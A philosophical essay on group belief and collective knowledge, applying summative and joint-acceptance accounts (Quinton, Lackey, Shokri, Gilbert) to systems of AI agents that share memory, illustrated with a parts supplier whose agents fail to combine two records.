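# Group belief and collective knowledge in systems of AI agents

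## What it means to say that a system of agents believes or knows

Group belief is the belief that people ascribe to a collective, such as a committee, a court or a company. News reports often say that a board believes a settlement serves its shareholders, that a research group believes German museums hold looted relics, or that the market is starting to believe a takeover will happen. Broncano-Berrocal collects such examples in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief* and asks what would make them true. Collective knowledge is the knowledge that people ascribe to a collective, as when they ask what a government knew before a war or what a manufacturer knew about its product. Both topics belong to social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how belief and knowledge depend on other people and on institutions.

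The same questions now come up for software. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and an AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. Developers often run several agents together and connect them through a message channel or shared files. Such a system can contain two facts that together settle a question even though no single agent has both. Whether the system then believes or knows the answer depends partly on how the agents work and partly on what "believe" and "know" mean, which philosophers were debating long before anyone applied the words to software.

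### Belief, acceptance and knowledge

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that people believe that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk, without reflecting on either and without the doubt that "I believe so" can suggest in conversation. The concept is useful because it helps explain and predict what people do. If a woman boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on provisions, an observer who supposes she believes a hurricane may be coming can make sense of these actions together and guess what she will do next.

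Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Some require a representation in the mind, while others look only at the pattern of actual and possible behaviour. Functionalists define a belief by its typical causes and effects, just as a hard drive is defined by what it does for a computer, whether it is made of steel or plastic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four connections that functionalists often have in mind. Thinking about premises one believes tends to produce belief in what plainly follows from them. Looking at a thing in good conditions tends to produce beliefs about how it is. Believing that an action would bring about a result, and wanting that result, tends to produce an intention to act. And people tend to assert what they believe when conditions favour candour.

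From here on, "belief" has a minimal functional sense, for both single agents and whole systems, until the arguments against that use come up. A state counts as a belief if it does enough of the following: comes from evidence, feeds inference, steers action and shows up in assertions. It does not have to be conscious. This standard is deliberately easy to meet. Daniel Dennett, who ties belief to patterns that make behaviour predictable, granted that on his view a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs. Most philosophers would not say that any existing chess program has them, and there are serious doubts about language models too.

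Acceptance can look just like belief from the outside. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston adopts L. Jonathan Cohen's definition of acceptance. To accept a claim is to have "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it, so that one reasons from it in some setting, whether or not one is convinced it is true. Alston's example is the captain of the defence in American football, who thinks the other side will most likely send a runner through the middle and lines up his players for that. He would not say he is sure of it, because nobody can be sure what a quarterback will do. Someone can also believe a claim without accepting it. They may believe that a ladder is sound but not accept that it is until they have tested the rungs, because a fall could hurt them badly.

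Alston lists six tendencies that go with believing something: to say yes when asked whether it is true, to feel that it is true, to believe what one takes to follow from it, to use it as a premise, to be surprised on learning that it is false, and to act in ways that would be appropriate if it were true. Acceptance brings all of them except the feeling. This makes it hard to distinguish what a company or a language model believes from what it merely accepts, because the feeling is the tendency an observer is least able to check.

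Alston's other contrast, that acceptance is voluntary and belief is not, is more useful here. He could not make himself believe, for example, that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts. Acceptance explains why a scientist can build years of work on a theory that she does not think literally true, and why a company can act on an official position that few of its staff would vouch for. An agent might be instructed to assume, for today's quotations, that all stock meets its specification, and reason from that assumption all day. If that instruction is deleted, the agent may well stop making the assumption. This resembles acceptance, except that whoever wrote the instructions made the choice.

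On the traditional analysis of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out, a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified. Philosophers have found counterexamples, and no replacement has won wide agreement, but most later accounts still treat knowledge as a kind of belief. Goldman (2004), in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, defines knowledge as true belief that someone reaches by reliable methods, meaning methods that generally yield true beliefs. On this definition, neither a lucky guess nor a well-founded mistake is knowledge.

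People use the word "know" to identify who is worth asking and to decide who is responsible for what happened. They often apply it to organisations too. Goldman quotes Sandy Berger, national security adviser under President Clinton, who remarked after the attacks of September 2001 that "the F.B.I. didn't know what it did know". Taken literally, the remark is a contradiction, but people still understand it, presumably because "know" can mean either that the information is somewhere in the organisation or that it is where someone can act on it.

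### Where the information sits

A system of language-model agents can hold information in four places: model weights, the contexts of individual instances, shared memory, and messages. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds to text. An instance is one running copy of a model, and several instances can run on the same weights at once. Each instance has its own context, which consists of the instructions, conversation, documents and tool results it is currently working from. Other instances have no access to that context unless something carries its contents across. Shared memory can do this. It is a store outside any instance, such as a database or a folder of notes, that several agents can read and write. Agents can also send messages, which enter the context of whichever instance reads them. An entry in shared memory or an unread message may be available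 to every agent without being in any agent's context.

Every copy of the model has whatever is in the weights. If the model learned the boiling point of water in training, the agents have nothing to pool about it, although a particular prompt may not elicit it. The hard cases concern contexts and stores, where one copy can have information that another lacks.

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, tested the limiting case of identical agents. They linked 48 agents in a network and gave them all the same model, the same social role and the same medical claim to judge, for instance that terbutaline is a treatment for asthma. Since the model and the message were identical, every agent started with the same belief, so their 48 matching answers are no better as evidence than one. The researchers then gave the agents random role labels, such as "mathematician"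 or "chemist", which changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little effect on overall consensus. Using models with further training on specialist texts, and so with different weights, changed consensus a great deal.

These experiments measure belief narrowly. An agent receives the claim and a multiple-choice question, and its belief is the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "correct", "incorrect" and "neither". That corresponds to the first tendency on Alston's list, saying yes when asked, but leaves out whether the agent would reason from the claim or act on it. In each of the ten rounds of discussion, an agent learned only its neighbours' roles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, not their reasons. Sharing only verdicts doesn't help when two agents each have half of the grounds for a claim and neither has reached a verdict.

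### The valve example

Three copies of one model run a parts supplier and share a memory. The ordering agent records that batch 40 uses valve V. The testing agent records that valve V fails above 80 °C. A customer asks the sales agent whether batch 40 can be run at 90 °C. The sales agent, which has read neither record, says that it is safe at that temperature.

This example assumes that both records are correct, that neither fact was in the training data, and that the agents exchanged no messages about them. Each fact is then in the store and in the context of the instance that recorded it. No instance has concluded that batch 40 is not safe at 90 °C, and no entry contains that conclusion, though anyone who read the two records side by side would see it immediately. If the valve's temperature limit had been in the weights, the ordering agent would have had both facts as soon as it learned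 what was in batch 40, and the example would be about one agent's failure to combine them.

People believe many things they have never spelled out. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than eleven. Dennett suggests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that such implicit beliefs need only be swiftly derivable from explicit ones. The danger of batch 40 follows in one short step from two entries in the firm's own records, so by this test the firm may believe that the batch is dangerous. But an agent that searches the records before it answers can reach that conclusion in moments, while one that never opens them will not reach it at all. Swiftness also comes in degrees, so the test sets no sharp line between what one believes implicitly and what merely follows from one's beliefs. Yet the firm told a customer that the batch was safe.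 Perhaps it believes that, or has no belief on the matter, or holds both beliefs at once in different departments, much as people sometimes seem to hold contradictory beliefs.

It is true that the batch is unsafe, and a test result and an order record strongly support the claim. On the traditional analysis, then, the firm knows that the batch is unsafe if it believes it. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (Hiller and Randall, 2022) argues that a group can know something that none of its members knows, and that the central issue is whether the group has a properly working epistemic structure. The parts supplier is a hard case on this view too. Its testing and record-keeping worked, but its sales agent answered a safety question without looking anything up. That could be a single lapse in a sound structure or a sign that the structure was never sound.

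The customer may well feel lied to. On the usual understanding, a group lies when it states something it believes to be false in order to deceive. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine points out that if the oil company BP lied when it called its oil-spill dispersants safe, it must have believed they were unsafe. The sales agent had no such belief about batch 40. Even if the firm did, a lie would also require an intention to deceive, and it is hard to say where in the system to look for one. But blame does not require a lie. The same essay ties a government's full responsibility for an unjustified invasion to what it knew "or at least should have known". A firm that had the test result on file very plausibly should have known, whether or not it did.

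### Summative and non-summative accounts

Philosophers' theories of group belief fall into two families, summative and non-summative. The terms go back to Anthony Quinton, who in 1975 distinguished two sorts of statement about groups. "The French middle class is thrifty" is summative: it is true because all, most or the most influential of its members are thrifty. "The British aristocracy is hierarchically arranged" is non-summative, since no single aristocrat is arranged in a hierarchy. Quinton thought that talk of a group's mind was always summative. Summative accounts hold that a group believes something only if enough of its members do, while non-summative accounts allow a group to believe something that few or none of its members believe. Broncano-Berrocal notes that summativists can appeal to voting rules and other features of the whole group, and that non-summativists can appeal to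 facts about individuals, such as their willingness to commit themselves to a common view. The two sides disagree about whether a group can believe something that none of its members believes.

The parts supplier is one of the disputed cases, because no instance believes that batch 40 is unsafe at 90 °C. It also raises a difficulty that human groups do not, since a summative account has to count members, and it is unclear whether three copies of one model are three members or one member in three places.

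Non-summative accounts differ a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) describes one on which a group believes what its members have openly committed themselves to letting stand as the group's view. Another focuses on how a system divides a task that is too large for any one person. Its standard example comes from Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a large ship, where some of the crew take bearings on different landmarks and a plotter combines them to fix the ship's position. The sailors taking the bearings need not know where the ship is. But the ship has a plotter whose whole job is to put the pieces together, and the parts supplier has not given anyone that job.

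## Group belief as the beliefs of members

If nobody at a firm thinks that a product is unsafe, it seems natural to conclude that the firm doesn't think so either. Summative accounts support this conclusion, mainly because only the members have minds. A company also has a charter and a bank account, but neither can take a claim to be true. Shokri, in *Group Belief*, quotes Anthony Quinton's view that ascribing a mental state to a group is "always an indirect way of ascribing such predicates to its members". Other attitudes seem to work the same way. As Shokri points out, it would be strange to call a group angry when none of its members is angry, and anyone who treats belief as an exception ought to explain why.

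Counting members' beliefs also keeps group belief tied to evidence. People cannot believe things at will, as Alston found with Salem, and their beliefs tend to change when the evidence does. If a group's belief consists of its members' beliefs, a board cannot come to believe that its product is safe just by voting. Jennifer Lackey defends an influential account of this kind. According to Dunn's review of her 2021 book, *The Epistemology of Groups*, she holds that people can authorise someone else to speak for them but not to believe or know for them.

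### Quinton's simple account

On the simplest version of this account, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. This works well when people only want a summary of opinion. *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, by Pettigrew, gives the example that Russia in 1916 believed Rasputin was dishonest, which is true if a substantial majority of Russians thought so. "Russia" can also refer to fewer people. The claim that Russia expected milder terms from Germany at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks a year or two later may be true because the Bolshevik government expected them, whatever everyone else thought.

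Margaret Gilbert, a leading critic of summative accounts, argues that a group doesn't believe something just because most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* illustrates her point with a philosophy department whose members all believe that eating meat is immoral but keep quiet because they fear how colleagues and students will react. Few people would say that the department believes it. One repair is to also require common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that most members believe the claim, knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Gilbert replies with an example of two committees that have the same members, one for the dress code and one for the phone system. It is common knowledge among the members that they all think spandex is unsuitable for the office, yet it sounds wrong to say that the phone committee believes this.

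This objection is weaker than it looks, because the statement may sound odd only because clothes have nothing to do with the phone committee's work. Lackey takes Gilbert's worry to be about relevance, using the example of an academic group whose members all think that Whole Foods sells the best red pepper hummus in Chicago. Shokri objects that the problem is instead that members don't know what the others believe. But the members of the phone committee do know, so this can't be the problem in their case.

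In a harder case, also from Shokri, the same experts serve as both a modern art jury and a classical art jury. Both juries judge the same work, and one finds it worthy of an award while the other rejects it. A summativist can say that the experts believe both that the work is good as modern art and that it is poor as classical art, and that these beliefs are compatible.

Gilbert also argues that a group can believe something without a majority of its members believing it. Politicians may vote for a ban that none of them personally supports because their voters demand it, and observers may then say that the group believes in the ban. The summativist can answer that the vote shows what the group accepts or what its policy is, rather than what it believes. Lackey calls such a result a group's "official position", which seems right here because the politicians might repeal the ban as soon as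 their voters changed their minds.

### Lackey's group agent account

Lackey replaces the simple majority with two conditions, which Dunn quotes. A group believes a claim if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it, and adding together the grounds of their beliefs "yields a belief set that is not substantively incoherent". Operative members are those whose role gives them a say in what the group decides or holds, such as a company's directors. Their grounds are the reasons, evidence and motives behind their beliefs. Lackey does not require unanimity, and Nagel (2023), in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, mentions her example of an academic department that believes something even though one member is sceptical.

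An example shows what the second condition is for. Five operative agents manage deliveries for a building firm, and three of them believe that a shipment of glass will arrive late. One thinks that the glass is on a ship and a strike has closed the port, another that it is on a lorry and snow has blocked the road, and the third that it is on a train and engineering works have slowed the line. The other two agents expect it on time. On the simple account, the firm believes that the glass will be late because a majority of the agents do. If 60 per cent is a significant share, the case also meets Lackey's first condition. But the three agents' combined grounds contradict each other, since one shipment cannot be on a ship, a lorry and a train at once, so on Lackey's account the firm does not hold the belief.

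Lackey has two reasons for ruling such cases out. One is that new evidence ought to count for or against a belief. If a photograph shows the glass on a lorry, it supports one agent's grounds and refutes those of the other two, and it is unclear whether the firm's supposed belief is now better or worse justified. The other is that a group must be able to use its beliefs in planning. The three agents agree that the glass will be late, but one would look for another port and another for a different road. If all three had believed the glass was on the train, but one blamed engineering works and another a shortage of drivers, their grounds would have been different but compatible, and the firm could have had the belief.

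However, people can believe things on incoherent grounds, and it is not obvious why groups cannot. Nagel imagines an anti-vaccination group that believes a vaccine does not prevent serious illness. Half its members think the disease is serious and the vaccine is fake, while the other half think the disease is mild, and some of them may grant that the vaccine works. The shared belief still predicts the group's behavior, including its complaints about government spending on the vaccine, and the group might expel anyone who denied the belief. Nagel suggests calling it irrational rather than denying that it exists.

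Pettigrew gives a case that is even harder for Lackey's account to handle. All eleven directors of a tobacco company believe that smoking causes cancer, but six remember the research correctly and five misremember which chemical does the damage. The two sets of grounds contradict each other, so on Lackey's account the board does not believe that smoking causes cancer. This is very hard to accept when all eleven believe it and have read the same research. Dunn adds that even compatible grounds can cause the problems Lackey worries about. If some security advisers think a country is stable because of its economy and others because of its politics, a recession will leave them as unsure what to make of their shared belief as conflicting grounds would. A condition strict enough to exclude that case would leave very few groups with beliefs.

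The building firm's agents might book overtime for the fitters and warn the customer about a delay, and guiding actions like these is much of what a belief is supposed to do. So the coherence condition seems to belong in an account of when a group's belief is rational or justified. Lackey's account of justified group belief already includes a similar requirement. Brown, in *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence*, explains that Lackey developed this account from puzzle cases about museum guards, most of whom justifiably believe the same claim on different grounds, and that it requires those grounds to be consistent when combined.

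### When members hide what they believe

Lackey's first condition depends on what the operative members actually believe, whether or not they tell each other. *The Group Agent Account and the Pluralistic Ignorance Problem* (2025) argues that this gives the wrong answer whenever a group is in pluralistic ignorance, where the members privately believe one thing, each thinks the others believe the opposite, and all of them talk and act as if they agreed with that opposite view. Social scientists have studied this in students' attitudes to alcohol, and it can also affect the decisions of company boards.

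Suppose every member of a jury believes, out of racial bias, that the defendant is guilty. Each is ashamed of the bias and hides it. They weigh the admissible evidence carefully, find that it overwhelmingly favours the defendant, and acquit him. On Lackey's account, the jury believes that he is guilty and is unresponsive to the evidence. That seems unfair to the jury, which did its job well even though its members were prejudiced. Lackey could reply that a verdict expresses acceptance rather than belief, since jurors have to reason from the admissible evidence whatever they privately think.

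Acceptance helps less with the article's main example. The directors of a tobacco company tell each other that research shows smoking to be dangerous, and they decide to deny it in public. Each of them secretly distrusts the research and thinks smoking is safe, but fears being sacked for saying so. The directors explain to senior managers that the company believes the research but cannot risk admitting it, and they take care to keep the conversation secret. Their private belief explains none of this, because a board that believed smoking was safe would have nothing to hide. Lackey herself holds that a group's beliefs must be able to figure in its deliberations, and the belief that smoking is safe cannot, because no director dares to voice it.

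She could say that the board is mistaken about its own beliefs, as people sometimes are about theirs. *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023), a comment on her book, observes that on her view groups are especially likely to lack self-knowledge. But boards do sometimes examine what they believe and whether their reasons are good, and it is hard to see how they could do so while being wrong about the belief under discussion. The objection succeeds on the minimal functional standard. The claim that smoking is dangerous comes from the evidence the board discussed, informs its reasoning and guides its actions, so it is a better candidate for the board's belief than anything the directors keep to themselves.

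Several repairs are possible, but each has a problem. If Lackey's account required common knowledge, it would no longer imply that the board believes smoking is safe, because no director knows that the others think so. But it still wouldn't imply that the board believes smoking is dangerous, since no director believes that. Another repair is to count what members openly say they believe. The board would then believe that smoking is dangerous, but any board would also believe whatever its directors say for effect. For example, the directors of an oil company might all say that its dispersants are safe without caring whether they are, each knowing that the others only want to win an argument with environmentalists.

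Counting only sincere statements deals with that case but excludes beliefs too obvious to mention. A group of mathematicians would not believe that 2 + 2 = 4 until enough of them had said so. One could instead count how many members accept the claim, but then members' beliefs would no longer determine what the group believes, so the account would not be summative. Group belief would also become largely voluntary, which would weaken the connection to evidence that made the summative view attractive.

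An operator of AI agents could look for this kind of mismatch by asking each instance the same question privately and on the shared channel. Different answers would not prove that an instance was hiding anything, since a model's answer can vary with wording or context. But if most instances gave one answer privately and the opposite answer on the channel, a summativist would have to decide which answers to count.

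### Shokri's alternative

Shokri keeps the requirement that members share a belief but changes what they have to believe. On his account, a group G believes a claim p if and only if a sufficient majority of its members believe "given G-based considerations, p" (pG) and are mutually aware that they do. Each member of that majority must therefore also believe that most of the group believes pG. G-based considerations include the group's rules, discussions, power relations and members' expectations of each other, so long as these affect what members think as well as what they do.

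His main example is ten friends choosing where to camp. Each has a favourite place that the others cannot stand, and after a long discussion they settle on Banff. None of them thinks Banff is best by her own preferences, but they all think it is best given the group's preferences, and they all know that the others think so. On his account, the group therefore believes that Banff is best. The silent philosophy department has no belief about meat, because its members don't know each other's views. The account also seems to handle the biased jury, since the jurors can each believe that the defendant is innocent given the court's rules and the admissible evidence, and that the others think so too.

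Shokri's account depends heavily on what "given" means. Shokri criticises Raimo Tuomela, whose account relies on acceptance, for allowing that a communist party may believe that capitalist countries will soon perish when no member personally believes it. Shokri regards this as pretence. Yet the members may well believe that, given the party's doctrine, capitalist countries will soon perish, and they may know that their comrades think the same. If that is enough, the party has the belief on Shokri's account too. He can insist that the group-based considerations must convince members that the claim is true. That excludes the party, but then it is hard to see how the friends can believe that Banff is the best place while also believing that it isn't. Shokri says that "given" marks an explanatory relation rather than an ordinary "if", and he leaves a fuller treatment for later work.

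The idea works best for claims about what is good for someone, because a campsite can be best for a group but second best for each person in it. It works less well for matters of fact, because whether a valve fails at 90 °C does not depend on the firm's rules and habits.

### Which agents count, and how many times

Applying any of these accounts to a system of AI agents requires deciding which agents are members and, for Lackey's account, which members are operative. Nagel raises this question about Google. She thinks that Google knows where she had dinner on the first night of a conference, because she searched for a restaurant, followed Google Maps to it, stayed for about 90 minutes and navigated back to her hotel. She is confident that no human at Google has any belief about it. She suggests that counting systems such as Google Maps as operative members could save the summative view. She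 also wonders whether Google is a new kind of agent, to which ordinary judgements about belief may not apply. At the parts supplier, software does all the work, so either some of the instances are operative members or the supplier has none.

By a reasonable test of authority, an instance is operative on a question if its output settles what the system records, says or does about it. The testing agent is then operative on temperature limits, the ordering agent on what each batch contains and the sales agent on what customers are told. But Pettigrew warns that the idea of an operative member is too crude for an organisation like the World Health Organization, where subcommittees may report to a main committee that must follow strict rules about how to use their findings. The same difficulty arises in systems where one agent divides a task among others and then combines their results.

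Instances can also be short-lived. If the testing agent shuts down after filing its result, the firm may have no member left who believes that valve V fails above 80 °C. A strict summativist would have to say that the firm then stopped believing it, even though the next agent to open the file will act on the result.

Copies make the counting harder still. Suppose a thousand copies of one agent receive the same instructions and the same engineer's report, and all conclude that a bridge is sound. Their agreement is about as much evidence as one copy's opinion, as with the 48 identical agents in the experiment by Savcisens and colleagues. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be right about 84 per cent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70 per cent of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

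A million people who trust the same false newspaper report are a million believers, because each could give up the belief without the others. The same can be true of copies of a model. If a thousand copies believe that a bridge is safe and one of them reads a later report of cracks, it may change its mind while the other 999 do not. So when a belief comes from what is in the agents' contexts, it seems right to count one believer for each context. When a belief comes from the weights, the case for counting many believers is weaker, because retraining the model could change the belief in all the copies at once.

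Even so, each member who holds a belief should not automatically count separately toward what the group believes. Nagel imagines a tobacco company that enlarges its board with people who sincerely think smoking is harmless, until the directors who know better are a tiny minority. Lackey's account arguably implies that the company now believes smoking is harmless. The company has to recruit the new directors and perhaps pay old ones to leave, whereas an operator of AI agents only has to start more copies. If two of the three instances on a safety panel think a bridge is unsafe and the third thinks it is safe, adding 97 copies of the third produces a panel on which 98 out of 100 think it is safe, though none of them has learned anything new about the bridge.

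Counting roles would be better than counting copies, so that a panel with three roles has three operative members however many copies work in each. If the copies in one role disagree, that role has no settled view. Counting roles stops an operator from adding votes by adding copies, but it does not make the votes independent. The experiment by Savcisens and colleagues suggests that different weights matter more for independence than different role labels.

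Nagel also concludes that, in the packed board case, the company's belief has changed completely but the company is just as responsible for the harm as before. If so, intuitions about responsibility may be a poor guide to what groups believe. That is a problem for Lackey, who argues in *Group belief* that the topic matters because belief, knowledge and culpable ignorance bear so closely on moral and legal responsibility.

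### What the parts supplier believes

No instance at the parts supplier believes that batch 40 is unsafe at 90 °C, so it makes no difference whether one counts instances or roles. Quinton's and Lackey's accounts both imply that the firm does not believe the batch is unsafe. Since knowledge requires belief, the firm does not know this either. Shokri's account implies the same, because no agent has reached the conclusion on group-based considerations or thinks that the others have.

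Whether the firm believes that the batch is safe depends on which members are operative. If the sales agent believes what it told the customer, then one agent out of three believes that the batch is safe, which is short of a majority. But if the sales agent alone decides what customers hear about safety, it is the only operative member on that question, and on Lackey's account the firm believes what it believes. Lackey could still say that the belief is unjustified. As Nagel explains, her account of justification includes a test of what would happen if the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and deliberated about it rationally. The parts supplier's agents would then consider the test result and the order record together, and the belief that the batch is safe would lose its support.

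This verdict lets a firm avoid awkward beliefs by giving the relevant facts to different agents who never share them. Nagel quotes Pettigrew on a tobacco company that arranges never to reach a collective view on the harms of its product. Pettigrew holds that such a company is still liable, because its procedures for forming beliefs are inadequate. A summativist can likewise blame the parts supplier for failing to work out that batch 40 is unsafe, but will find it harder to explain how the supplier differs from a firm that never tested valve V. Neither firm has a member who believes that batch 40 is unsafe, so on the summativist's account neither firm believes it, yet the supplier could find out by reading two of its own records.

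## Group belief as joint acceptance

Members of a group can agree on a view that few of them hold, and much of what people call a group's belief seems to come about this way. Margaret Gilbert builds her account on such agreements. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987) she called it the "joint acceptance" model. She later restated it in terms of commitment, so that the members of a group collectively believe a claim if and only if they are jointly committed to believe it as a body. De Ridder (2022), in *Group belief reconceived*, treats this as mostly a change of wording.

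### Gilbert's joint commitment

Joe says "Lovely day!" to Karen, who agrees because she wants to be pleasant. They then meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, consider Karen's statement correct whatever she and Joe privately think. In their view, it is enough that the two have openly shown each other that they are willing to let the claim stand as the pair's view.

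A joint commitment differs from a personal one in how it begins and ends. If Jake decides to go to the store, he commits himself, and he can end the commitment by changing his mind. A joint commitment begins when all the parties openly express their readiness for it, so that this readiness is common knowledge among them. It normally ends only when they all agree to drop it, as Andersen (2017) explains in a discussion of collective belief in science.

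While a joint acceptance lasts, the parties must together act as a single believer of the claim would. What this requires depends on the claim. People who collectively believe that smoking is bad have a reason not to smoke, while people who collectively believe in the big bang are mainly limited in what they can say. If a member flatly contradicts the claim when speaking as part of the group, the others have standing to rebuke her, because she owed it to them not to do so. She can still say that she personally doubts the claim.

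Gilbert counts members' standing to rebuke one another as evidence for her account, since shared belief alone does not produce it. In her example, the members of a philosophy department share a view about eating meat but keep quiet about it, and any of them could defend meat-eating in public without breaking a commitment to the others.

Raimo Tuomela adapted the idea to organisations in which only some members, the operative members, make decisions. On his account, which Shokri quotes in full, the operative members jointly accept a claim while exercising their authority, and ought to keep accepting it. The other members, once informed, tend to go along with it or at least ought to. The operative members must also mutually believe that they have jointly accepted the claim, and the group must mutually believe that the other members are going along with it. So if a company's board accepts a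 sales forecast, a warehouse manager who hears about it ought to plan deliveries around it, even if she thinks it is far too high.

### A grade that no examiner thinks right

Suppose a committee of four examiners must agree on one grade for an essay. Two think it deserves an A and two think it deserves a C, but they all agree to give it a B. All four think B is the wrong grade, so on Quinton's simple account the committee believes that the essay does not deserve a B. On Gilbert's account, the committee believes that the essay deserves a B if the examiners have agreed to let that stand as their view of what it deserves.

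The examiners' later behavior fits Gilbert's account better. An examiner who tells the student "the committee thought this was an A" has misreported the committee's view, and her colleagues can complain. She may still say that she would have given it an A herself. She cannot change the grade on her own, but has to ask the others to reopen the discussion. The university will also use the B to calculate the student's degree. The B therefore guides action and is reflected in what people assert, which are two of the marks of belief in the minimal functional sense.

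The committee's view has a much weaker connection to the evidence. In *The epistemic features of group belief*, Mathiesen (2006) argues that a group's views can aim at truth and be rational, but that on Gilbert's account they are unlikely to be rational. The grade suggests why, since the examiners chose the B so that they could go home, when two of them thought the essay deserved an A and two thought it deserved a C.

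One could defend the B as a sensible estimate. If each examiner thought her colleagues graded as well as she did, their disagreement would give her a reason to move towards the middle. But then she might well come to believe that B was right, and the committee would no longer hold a view that all its members reject. The example supports Gilbert's view best when the members compromise without changing their minds, which is also when the grade depends least on the evidence.

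### Lackey's objection from direction of fit

Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, because they are supposed to match how things are. Desires have a world-to-mind direction, because a person who has one tries to make the world match it. Beliefs resemble a shop's list of its stock, and desires resemble its list of what it wants to have. If the shelf holds ten valves and the stock list shows twelve, someone should correct the list. If the other list shows twelve, someone should buy two more valves.

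Lackey uses this distinction against Gilbert, and *Group belief and direction of fit* (Brown, 2023) sets out the argument. A belief must aim to fit the world, but members of a group can jointly accept a claim only because it is useful to them. For example, tobacco directors who know that smoking is harmful may agree, for financial reasons, on the position that it is safe. The resulting state depends on what the group wants, so it is more like a desire than a belief. A group can therefore meet Gilbert's conditions without believing the claim. This shows that joint acceptance isn't enough for belief by itself, not that it never amounts to belief. Some critics go further and say that what Gilbert describes is never belief.

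Gilbert answers by separating the members' motives from the group's reasons. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (Townsend, 2015) quotes Gilbert's example of an alliance of three states that believes bombing a certain country will achieve the alliance's goal. Each state now wants the bombing to stop, for reasons of its own, but the delegates don't discuss those reasons. One asks whether bombing will really work, another says it is just as likely to backfire given their opponents, and the rest agree. The alliance has given up its belief for a reason that bears on whether the belief is true, whatever the delegates' motives.

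This shows that a group can have reasons its members do not share. However, the alliance may not be responding to evidence. If the bombing had been working well, the delegates would still have wanted it to stop and would probably have found another argument. A belief that fits the world should depend on the evidence, but the outcome here may depend only on what the three states want.

Gilbert and Pilchman also warn against judging groups by an account of belief that philosophers developed for individuals. The warning is reasonable when applied to feelings of conviction, which a committee can hardly have. It is a weaker answer to Lackey, because Gilbert and Pilchman suggest that all belief may aim at truth.

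### Two repairs

An obvious repair is to require some connection between joint acceptance and truth. Lackey doubts that any such condition will work, because people form beliefs through wishful thinking, and a group should be able to do the same. De Ridder replies that even a wishful thinker regards what he believes as true, so the condition should require only that the group regard what it accepts as true. One version would require every operative member to believe the claim. This excludes the case of the tobacco directors, but it also excludes the cases in which a group believes something its members don't, which were a large part of the account's appeal.

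De Ridder therefore applies the condition to the procedure. Each operative member must believe that the procedure they used to settle on the claim is reliable, meaning likely to produce true answers, but need not believe the claim itself. If the examiners think that splitting the difference usually gives the right grade, the committee can believe that the essay deserves a B even though each of them thinks the method has failed this time. If they split the difference only to end the meeting, the committee does not believe that the essay deserves a B. De Ridder accepts that this makes genuine group belief much rarer than defenders of joint commitment had supposed.

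Townsend changes what the members commit themselves to. He proposes that a group believes a claim if and only if its members are jointly committed to the claim as true, which requires them to have settled whether it is true. A commitment to having the belief does not require this. For example, a company might commit itself to believing that its product is harmless because the belief would be good for business, without having settled whether the product is harmless.

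His proposal excludes one of Gilbert's examples. Roz thinks no country is ever justified in taking up arms against another, but when Mark forcefully defends defensive war, she says "Yes, indeed" to avoid an argument. Gilbert would let either of them say "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable." Townsend doubts that they believe it, because they have not really settled the question. To adopt either repair is to concede that Lackey's objection succeeds against the original account, though both repairs keep the idea that members can form a group's belief together.

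### The same test applied to summative accounts

Brown replies that members' beliefs do not reliably fit a group's evidence either. A summativist would probably say that a group's evidence depends on the evidence its members have. It might include any evidence that at least one member has, or only evidence that most members have. Brown gives a counterexample for each possibility.

In the first case, everyone in a department believes that Dr X will be the next chair, because it is Dr X's turn and Dr X is clearly competent. The head of the university then tells Dr X privately that someone else will get the job. The department now has strong evidence against its belief, because one of its members has that evidence. But only Dr X has any reason to reconsider. Most members still believe that Dr X will be chair, so on a summative account the department does too.

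For the second, Brown gives the example of ten detectives who all know that Bill has confessed to a murder and that his fingerprints are on the victim's wallet. Five other facts, about the time and place of the murder, where Bill was 35 minutes earlier, and the trains that morning, together show that he could not have reached the scene in time. Eight detectives know each of these facts, but every detective is missing one. All ten believe that Bill is guilty, although each of the facts that together clear him is known to most of them.

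Lackey's requirement of coherent grounds does not solve the problem. In a version of her museum example, 100 guards all believe that a thief was a man. They fall into five groups of twenty, each relying on a different clue, such as the thief's goatee. The clues are consistent, so Lackey's account implies that the guards as a group believe the thief was a man. But each group also has evidence against another group's clue. Some guards know, for instance, that the goatee was fake. If the guards shared all their evidence, they would have no reason left to think that the thief was a man. Lackey says that the group's belief is unjustified, but by Brown's test it is doubtful that her account should count it as a belief at all.

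A summativist can answer that individuals overlook evidence too. Brown replies that individuals usually do so because the evidence is complicated or time is short, whereas the department has only two simple facts to compare. This seems right, and it shows that on summative accounts, a group's beliefs need not respond to everything its members know.

Even so, Lackey's account keeps part of its advantage over Gilbert's. The department's problem is that nobody has passed on the news. If Dr X emails her colleagues, they will change their minds, and the department's belief will change too. Better communication would not help the examiners, who all had the whole essay when they agreed on a grade that none of them thought it deserved.

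Brown concludes that belief's direction of fit favours functional accounts. She reaches a similar conclusion about interpretationism, which ascribes beliefs to a group when treating it as a rational agent makes its behaviour easier to predict. Neither conclusion helps Gilbert's account, because functional accounts and interpretationism both make responsiveness to evidence part of what belief is, and Gilbert's account does not.

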